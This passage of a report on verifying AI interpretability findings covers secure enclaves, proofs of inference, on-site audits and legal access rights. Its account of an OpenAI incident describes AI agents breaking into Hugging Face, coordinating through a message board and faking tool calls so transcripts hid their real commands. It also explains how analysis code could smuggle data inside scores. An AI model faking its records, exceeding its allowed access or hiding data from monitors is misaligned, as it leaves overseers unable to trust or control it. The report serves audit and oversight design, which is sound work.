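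3. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint (a hash) of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the whole set, and this signed statement is the attestation.
4. Both parties compare the fingerprints with the ones they expect. Each includes a new random number in its request, so that nobody can answer with an old attestation.
5. The developer sends in the weights, the dictionary and the code that runs the model, all encrypted. The reviewer sends in the scenarios and the analysis code. Nothing runs until both sides have approved the code.
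6. The enclave runs the analysis, sends the agreed results to the agreed people and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

The comparison in step 4 is useful only if people know what software a fingerprint stands for. Ideally, anyone can build the software from public source code and get an identical file with the same fingerprint. The software also needs to block outside access. If it accepted remote log-ins, for example, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the fingerprints.

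Approving code is awkward when it is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let each side black out passages of code, provided the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. The reviewer then knows a hidden passage can't leak the scenarios. But it could still do the wrong calculation, for example by steering at the wrong layer, so the reviewer of the example model should insist on seeing all the code that records or changes activations.

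If the enclave runs in the developer's own data centre, the weights never leave the building, and the reviewer gets most of the benefit. New scenarios normally stop being secret once they pass through the developer's servers, but in an enclave they stay secret, so the reviewer can reuse them. However, the developer can't check them for dangerous tasks first, so it would have to accept the reviewer's word or have someone both sides trust read them.

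### The trials so far

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran the first trial between two organisations, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial used nothing secret. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the small open model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential data. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files and compute the answer. The trial showed that staff at two organisations could complete the procedure, but not that either organisation would trust it with anything valuable.

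A year later, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) added a public log of statements signed by the enclave. Each statement links the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data to the final score. This would suit the example well, because critics could check which files produced the reviewer's result without receiving any of them.

Their prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, which use ordinary processors instead of GPUs. It was extremely slow:

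| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with the unprotected processor.) At 1.84 tokens per second, the 86 million tokens of the example's steering test would take about a year and a half, even on this small model. Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave was only about 10% slower than the same cores without it. The enclave cost twice as much as the unprotected processor mainly because it needed a larger machine.

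Schnabl and colleagues quantized the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit it into memory. They also designed a way for the enclave to do the quantization and sign a statement that the quantized model came from the original. Quantization is reasonable for a benchmark, where a slightly worse score may not matter much, but it is a bad idea when checking a disputed feature, because the developer trained the feature's dictionary on the original model's activations, which quantization changes.

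GPU enclaves remove most of the speed problem. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for an H100. If that figure holds for larger jobs, an enclave would add fewer than 20 GPU-hours to the 400 that the steering test needs.

The Gemini trial used one of these GPUs. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it for Google DeepMind in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret. AVERI's prompts came from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, which had kept them in reserve so that no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and Google agreed to run them without being able to read them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*,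 the evaluators couldn't see the weights either.

This was progress, since both sides finally had something to lose. But the evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. Rewriting all the code that runs Gemini from open-source parts would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also can't rebuild the operating system exactly, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

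Enclaves protect customers from the company that runs the computers, assuming it doesn't conspire with the chip maker. In the Gemini trial, the company that ran the computers had also made the model. This is probably fine when the aim is to keep test questions from accidentally entering the training data. But if critics suspect the developer of supplying the wrong checkpoint, someone other than the developer should check the attestation.

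Size is the other obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100, while the example model needs 16 across two machines. Trask and colleagues describe enclaves that span many machines as the next milestone. Building them is partly a research problem, because the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs might leak information about a model. A developer could start with a smaller model, but would be trying something new with the example model.

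Enclave hardware has also had physical weaknesses, so an attestation from a machine in the developer's own building is good evidence against a mix-up or casual cheating but weaker evidence against determined fraud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers. A cheating developer would then have to defeat every maker's hardware, though a thief could get the weights by breaking any one of them.

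### A design for steering inside an enclave

None of these trials let an evaluator read or change activations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a "de facto glass-box" architecture that would allow this. The design puts the model in an enclave and adds a standard set of commands for examining it. The commands return the results of an analysis but never the weights. A separate stage controls what leaves the enclave, to limit how much anyone could extract.

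For the example model, the reviewer would need perhaps three such commands. One would return the feature's strength at each token of a text, another would return full activations to analysis code inside the enclave, and the third would add a direction at the dictionary's layer while the model generates text. The design also has three versions, which divide trust differently between the parties, so a developer that would never send its weights to an outside facility might still accept an enclave on its own premises.

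According to the proposal, the underlying enclave technology is ready for production, but the commands for examining the model still need to be built and tested. The claim about readiness seems optimistic for a trillion-weight model, since so much of the Gemini trial relied on one GPU and on trust in Google. Building the commands may be easier than it sounds, because free tools already steer open models of this size. Someone would have to adapt those tools to run inside an enclave and get both sides to approve the code.

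### Remote interfaces and the approval problem

A reviewer can also work remotely without an enclave. NDIF, the shared US research system, allows this for open models. A researcher uses a library called NNsight to write a short program that names the activations to read or change, then sends it to a server that already has the model loaded. The server carries out the instructions as the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. The researcher doesn't need a GPU or a copy of the model.

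NDIF's models are public, so it has no weights to protect. A developer could offer the same kind of service for a secret model if it limited which operations users could run and how much data they got back. The team that ran the 2024 enclave trial suggested NNsight as a way for researchers to propose an audit without learning the details of the model's architecture.

The reviewer still has to trust that the server did what the program asked. There is a simple test for accidental errors. If the server adds *αv* to the activations, a feature's reading just after that point should change by a known amount:

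$$(w \cdot h' + b) - (w \cdot h + b) = \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

With a push of strength 8 and *w* · *v* equal to 0.5, the reading, taken before the dictionary sets negative values to zero, should rise by 4 at every token. If it doesn't, the server has used the wrong layer, direction or strength. This check can't detect fraud, because a dishonest operator could calculate the expected reading and return it.

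The usual obstacle to exploratory work is that a person must approve each query. A reviewer might notice that the feature is active on an odd word, remove the word, try a synonym and then look at a neighbouring passage. Each step depends on the last, and a day's work could involve 40 of them. In the 2024 trial, everything except the transfer and computing took about 27 minutes. At that rate, 40 queries would take 18 hours of everyone's time, even if the right people were already on a call. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review were again the main bottleneck in 2026.

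A developer that approves every query can also see where the reviewer is heading. An employee uncomfortable with a line of questioning could take a long time to answer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine outside scrutiny will need scalable technical infrastructure and simpler procedures.

A better arrangement is to approve each type of operation once, in the written agreement's list of permitted operations. Software would enforce that list and a daily limit on outgoing data, and staff would read the log afterwards. Only requests outside those limits would need human review, which should have a deadline. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations that may feed into voluntary standards. A list of pre-approved operations would be a useful addition to those standards.

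### How much data needs to leave

Egress, the amount of data that leaves the protected environment, varies greatly with what the reviewer asks to take out. For comparison, the example model's weights take up 1 terabyte.

| What leaves | Size | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One layer's activations for all 2,000 transcripts | 1.3 TB | 1.3 times as large |
| Text from the 4,300 steering runs | 350 MB | About 1/3,000 |
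| The feature's strength at every token of the transcripts | 80 MB | 1/12,500 |
| One four-byte score per transcript | 8 KB | 1/125,000,000 |

Any limit loose enough to let the first row's 1.3 terabytes of activations through would also let a full copy of the weights through, so it wouldn't protect the weights. This is a comparison of size and doesn't mean that the activations contain the weights. The reviewer should analyse the activations where they are and take away only the results.

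With one score per transcript, a thief who controlled every outgoing byte would need 125 million reviews to steal the weights. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each would only halve that number. Such a limit on outgoing data works even if the reviewer is dishonest or someone has broken into the account, provided that it applies to the total over the whole review and that data can't leave by another route.

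Even a small file can do harm. Eight kilobytes can hold about 1,300 words of English, enough for a password, the outline of a training method or instructions for making something dangerous. If the transcripts were private conversations, 2,000 scores from a well-chosen probe might show which users had discussed an illness.

Malicious analysis code could also hide other data in the scores. A four-byte number can take more than 4 billion values, far more than anyone needs to report a feature's strength, so the code could put a plausible score in the leading digits and other data in the rest. Rounding every score to one of 1,000 values limits each one to about 10 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes for the whole set. Both sides should agree on the rounding before they approve the code.

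If the protected environment releases only one number per transcript, the reviewer can repeat a count but can't check the recording or the label. The reviewer has to be able to run those checks inside the environment, even if only a short summary comes out.

### Checking that it was the disputed checkpoint

All this work is wasted if the developer loads the wrong model. This could happen by accident, because developers save many checkpoints with similar names. Using the wrong one could also make a big difference to the result, as it would have in the suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

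The easiest safeguard is a fingerprint of the weights file. Nobody can recover the weights from it, so publishing it reveals no trade secret. Fingerprinting the example model at 1 gigabyte per second would take about 17 minutes. The developer should publish fingerprints of the weights, the dictionary, the scenarios and the code when it publishes the finding.

A fingerprint made after the dispute began shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was fingerprinted. The developer could have picked a more convenient checkpoint before then, so the reviewer would have to rely on older evidence. If the developer's original report gave feature strengths for particular passages, the reviewer could check whether the supplied model and dictionary produce the same values. Saved activations would be a stronger test, as long as someone can show that they date from before the dispute. Even these may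 not distinguish two checkpoints saved a few hours apart.

A matching fingerprint for a file on disk also doesn't prove that the server loaded that file. Attestation mostly solves this problem, because approved software inside the enclave can fingerprint the weights as they arrive and include the result in the signed statement. Cryptographic proof goes further by showing mathematically that particular weights produced a particular reply, without requiring trust in the hardware.

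| | What it establishes | Covers activations and steering | Extra computing | What the reviewer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | This file matches the one from an earlier date | No | Minutes | Whoever loads the file |
| Attestation | This machine loaded these files and this code | Yes, if the approved code does both | Under 5% on one GPU | The chip makers and whoever checks the signature |
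| Cryptographic proof (FlashProve) | These weights produced this reply | Not as released | 70 to 95 times the GPU time | The mathematics and the checking software |

Proof that the right model ran is not enough to rule out deception, since a developer could still hide failed experiments. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

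### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, free software for proving which model wrote a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that without it, a user can't tell whether a reply came from the promised model or from one that a routing service or an attacker has substituted. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone did a computation correctly. The proof reveals nothing about the secret numbers used in the computation.

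The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds it to one exact set of weights. The developer can later produce a proof for each reply, which anyone can check against the commitment without having the weights. Anthropic's team tested this on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment took 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. One H100 proved about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took 17 seconds on ordinary processors.

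FlashProve can prove which AI model produced an answer. It is more than 5,000 times faster than the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

That multiple overstates the extra computing time the example would need. If proving time rises in proportion to the weights used per token, one GPU could prove about 37 tokens per second for the example model. Proving all 86 million tokens of the steering test would take about 640 GPU-hours, compared with 400 to generate them. The gap is small because Anthropic's comparison is with a busy server that uses its GPUs efficiently, while agent runs leave GPUs idle much of the time. The proving estimate leaves out the extra work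 that long texts need, so the real figure would be higher.

Text length is a more serious obstacle. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) notes that each request is limited to 1,024 tokens. The agent runs in the example are 20,000 tokens long. This limit may not last. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* (noze) reports early figures for another system, Attestable, which proved a sequence of about 16,000 tokens from the smaller Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens per second.

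The proofs would also be large, totaling about 1.6 terabytes for the whole steering test at FlashProve's size per token, which is more than the model itself. Because FlashProve produces its proofs after the model has replied, reviewers can request proofs for just a random sample of runs. Suppose the developer hands over 4,300 finished runs and the reviewer then picks 43 at random to be proved. If another model had produced 10% of the runs, there would be about a 1% chance that the sample included none of them. The proofs for the 43 runs would total 16 gigabytes.

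The team used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol's main guarantees, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The program that generates proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it should normally make an honest proof fail, which the reviewer would notice. It might also leak something about the weights, so the developer has more reason to worry than the reviewer.

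Anthropic tested a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights, but the example model has 8-bit weights. If its developer had to reduce the weights' precision to produce a proof, the proof would cover a slightly different model from the one in dispute.

### Proving a steered run

As released, FlashProve can't verify the steering experiment central to the example dispute. It proves that the committed weights produced a reply. In a steered run, the reply comes from the weights plus a change to the activations at one layer, so even an honest developer couldn't produce a valid proof for it. A proof about the reply also gives the reviewer no information about the intermediate activations.

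Nothing in the mathematics prevents a proof of a model's reply from also covering interpretability measurements and interventions, because the proof already has to account for the calculation at every layer, including the activations. An extended version could treat a feature's strength as one more output, since computing it takes very little arithmetic. It could also include the step that adds *αv*, which is simpler than almost anything else the model does. Someone would have to write this version, prove that it is secure and check that the extra outputs don't reveal too much.

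A workaround might be possible for the simplest kind of steering, which adds the same vector at every token. This is equivalent to giving the layer a fixed offset, so the developer could commit to a second model with the offset built in. But the commitment hides the weights, so the reviewer would also need proof that the two models differ only in that offset. Testing the disputed feature and ten controls would require 11 such models.

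In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe an approach that may be easier to adapt. The developer commits to a record of the whole computation, and the checker then asks to see randomly chosen parts of it. They tested this on Llama-2-7B, and it is much faster than a full proof. Because the record includes intermediate values, a reviewer could in principle ask for those at the dictionary's layer. However, each part the developer opens reveals some information that a zkSNARK would hide, and a sample can miss a small change.

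For now, attestation is the only one of the three methods that can be used to verify a steered run. FlashProve would be more useful for checking whether the product uses the reviewed checkpoint. After the review, the developer could publish a commitment to that checkpoint and prove that a sample of short replies to customers came from it. The enclave would have to compute the same commitment from the weights it loaded, or the proofs might refer to a different file. Without this check, a reviewer could settle the dispute about the example model while customers were using another checkpoint.

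## Working at the developer's offices, and the right to report

No enclave yet lets a reviewer steer a trillion-weight model. If the developer of the example model agreed to a review in December 2026, the practical option would be to give the reviewer a desk, a company laptop and an account on the internal research system. OpenAI and Anthropic both hosted staff from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, on roughly these terms in 2026. The METR staff learned a lot in a short time, but each company could decide afterwards how much of the evidence to make public.

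### What a visitor can do

On site, the reviewer can run the developer's steering code on the system it was written for, with an engineer nearby who can diagnose crashes. The reviewer can also follow up an odd result immediately, whereas in an enclave both sides might have to approve each new query.

The biggest advantage of working on site is probably access to the team that made the finding. The team may know things that nobody wrote down, such as that it tried four layers before this one, or that steering any harder made the model repeat itself. Having tried other layers raises the chance that the result was luck, and the repetition supports the critics' suspicion that steering damages the model.

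METR's work at OpenAI shows how much such conversations can change. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. The plan was for a two-day visit, and OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts. The researchers asked how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts and learned on a second visit that it had searched for signs of the break-in, so the sample couldn't show how common the behaviour was. For a third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board where they coordinated the attack.

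On the third visit, the researchers also learned that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages and reasoning, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. They had taken it for a stage of some project. A reviewer who is new to a model's internals will make similar mistakes, so it helps to be able to return after writing a first draft.

Being on site also made small requests easy. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the researchers developed a method to estimate them, and OpenAI looked up 20 exact times so they could test the method.

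### The developer still supplies the evidence

The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not query the main model involved, an internal research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the attack and that its own researchers could not use it either. The researchers noticed no sign that anyone had redacted the transcripts, but they relied mostly on OpenAI's word that nobody had.

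They did find a good way to check whether the transcripts were complete. The message board was a separate record, so they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

The reviewer of the example model could use the same method to look for experiments the developer left out. The system that assigns GPUs to jobs normally keeps its own log. The reviewer could draw 100 of the interpretability team's jobs from that log and look for each one in the team's list of experiments. If the list omits 5% of the jobs, the sample has only a 0.6% chance of missing all of them. This works only if the people who compiled the list couldn't also edit the log.

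Records can be wrong even when the developer is honest. In about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts, the agents had faked some of their own tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes that METR found were small tests of the technique, but a transcript like this could show the example model leaving a log alone when the model had deleted it. The reviewer should count forbidden actions by checking the sandbox after each run as well as reading the transcript.

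The researchers also depended on an OpenAI model to read most of the evidence. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly $400,000 of free credits. That is about twelve times the tripled computing bill for the example's two behavioural tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that took part in the attack. METR warns that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. A reviewer who uses the developer's model to grade transcripts or label features has the same problem. Grading a random sample by hand helps, as does using an open model from another company to grade the rest.

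OpenAI also controlled the pace of the work through its rate limit, which it raised from 40 million tokens a minute at the start to 400 million by the third visit. A less willing company could have slowed the work by keeping the original limit, without refusing any request.

### What the companies agreed to

METR's first reviews for Anthropic dealt with the company's written arguments. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model works against its own developer. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and gave further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR found the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again had the unredacted text and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, starting with their scope.

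Later projects went further. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks. That is about 28 weeks of one person's time, compared with at most 18 days for the investigation at OpenAI.

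While that assessment was under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, though according to EconoTimes it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

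| Work | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 sabotage report (March 2026) | A document review | The unredacted report | METR judged the redactions in public |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack (August 2026) | 3 people, 6 days | About 1,300 transcripts, nine OpenAI researchers, no queries to the main model | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| Anthropic, research speed-up (November 2026) | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could say that it had |
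| Anthropic, employee-like access (from October 2026) | 6 people | Company equipment and internal tools | No veto, but some required redactions |

None of these four was a re-run of an interpretability finding, and METR doesn't describe any project in *Updates*, its list of publications, as one. The closest are two three-week exercises in which outsiders attacked a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. A METR researcher did this at Anthropic, and one researcher each from METR and Redwood did it at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which suggests that three or four weeks is long enough for skilled outsiders to find things the company had missed. However, an attacker needs only one success, while the reviewer of the example model has to work out the cause of a modest difference between two rates.

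### Publishing the conclusion without the evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic had the same broad right to redact non-public information but used it very differently. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and some of the others were paraphrased. OpenAI also removed some numbers and some background on how the main model was trained. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions.

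In the speed-up assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate on the main benchmark measure (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But readers can't see the intermediate measures or the estimates of algorithmic progress behind METR's judgement. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which gives readers more reason to want to see it.

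The chair of the House of Commons business and science committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated December 4, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish business, refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, which had also been withheld from the public. White said the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

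The right to publish a conclusion is still worth having. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had also read the private version of the risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. Only someone who had read both versions could have told the public that Anthropic was less certain than its public statement suggested.

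For a disputed interpretability finding, though, a bare conclusion isn't enough. Suppose the reviewer of the example model runs the 325 new scenarios and counts 10 forbidden actions normally, 29 when the disputed feature is suppressed, and an average of 20 under the ten controls. The critics are then at least partly right, because suppressing something unrelated causes about half the rise. If the developer redacts the control results, the public sees only 10 and 29, which seem to fully confirm the finding. A rival would learn nothing about how to build the model from the figure of 20. The developer has a better case for hiding the layer number or the model's width, and readers can follow the argument without either.

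Reviewers may also hesitate to complain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges criticising redactions could cost it future access to companies. During the OpenAI investigation, the researchers worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. METR says this worry affected some of its choices during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Such pressure is a good reason to settle the publication terms before the work starts, when the reviewer has no findings to bargain over.

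A company can also cut a review short. Partway through the speed-up assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny says METR had not yet reached a conclusion about the split. The public knows about the dropped check only because METR reported it.

### What outside experts want

Brundage and colleagues say that access usually depends on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing, governance records and staff, in proportion to what the audit is meant to establish. For the most sensitive material, they suggest showing it on site to only part of the team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an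 AI system summarise it. An AI summary would be a poor substitute in the example, because the reviewer would have to trust one model's summary of another's activations.

Their publication rule would suit the example better. Under it, the company gets a chance to correct factual errors but may not unduly influence the conclusions. The public may get a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the full one. If Anthropic had followed this rule, someone outside the company and METR might have been able to check the redacted evidence.

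Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for its work at OpenAI or for the speed-up assessment at Anthropic, but independence is difficult in such a small field. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic offered one member of the METR team a job. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

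Cotra (2026), one of the METR researchers who went to OpenAI, doubts that the field is ready for audits at all. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity that September, Cotra argues that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. This is a strong objection to asking an auditor whether a model is "safe". It applies less to the example model, because the parties have already written down a specific claim and the result that would count against it. But it supports publishing the control results, since critics who see only the reviewer's verdict still have to rely on opaque judgement.

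Another drawback of employee-like access is that a company can host only a few evaluators at that level. Goyal and colleagues contrast such a small group with a larger body of auditors who have less access and more independence. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If the reviewer leaves behind working code and scenarios, a second reviewer could repeat the steering test in much less than four weeks.

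### What the law can compel

The European Commission has the strongest legal power over access. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or when the company's documents aren't enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

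Steering would plausibly count as "other technical means", though the Act doesn't mention activations. The bigger limitation is that critics can't use Article 92 themselves and would have to persuade the AI Office that the dispute about the example model affects compliance or systemic risk. The Act's scientific panel of experts can also send the office an alert, which is probably the most promising route. The developer claims that its model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, and that claim bears directly on whether the company's other safety tests are valid.

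The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where the company can't find a suitable evaluator. This commitment covers evaluating a model's risks, but doesn't give anyone a right to reproduce a finding the company has published.

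California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety information but gives outside reviewers no right of access. Its duty to report incidents is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that even the attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger it, because the law concentrates on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A disputed feature would fall well outside that scope. A review agreement could, however, copy the law's rule on redactions. A developer that removes information from a document it must publish has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

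Federal audit requirements in the United States are still proposals, according to Goyal and colleagues. Meanwhile, Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge like this leaves open which evaluators the companies will work with, what they may examine and when they may start.

For the example model, the reviewer will almost certainly depend on the developer's consent. Under voluntary access, the company can help a great deal, as OpenAI did when it invited the researchers back twice. It can also drop a check halfway through or turn down a parliamentary committee, as Anthropic did, without breaking any publicly known agreement.

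### Clauses for the review agreement

The written agreement for the example model sets out the claim, the tests, the tolerances and the result that would count as failure. It also needs terms for access and publication. The time limits below are suggestions.

1. The developer preserves the evidence from the day someone disputes the finding. This includes the checkpoint, the dictionary, the code, the 200 scenarios, the 2,000 transcripts and the logs of the team's computing jobs. The developer may lock the checkpoint away, as OpenAI did with its research model, provided that it unlocks it for the review.
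2. Access begins within 30 days of signing and lasts four weeks. The reviewer can return for another week after sharing a first draft. If the developer misses the starting date, the reviewer may say so publicly.
3. The reviewer writes the new scenarios, chooses the control directions and can spend the agreed 6,600 GPU-hours freely. Unplanned tests are allowed, and the report identifies them as unplanned.
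4. The reviewer can interview the people who made the finding, without their managers present, and can draw random samples from the developer's logs.
5. The developer has ten working days to correct factual errors and propose redactions. It may remove details of the architecture and training methods, personal data and hazardous material. It may not remove the number of runs and forbidden actions in any condition, including every control. If the two sides disagree, a person they both named beforehand reads the full text and decides.
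6. The reviewer may publish a list of every request that the developer refused, delayed or dropped. For each redaction, the report gives the type of information removed and says whether the conclusion depends on it. METR found that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the secret, and in those cases the reviewer can at least say that something important is missing. This right continues if the developer ends the review early.
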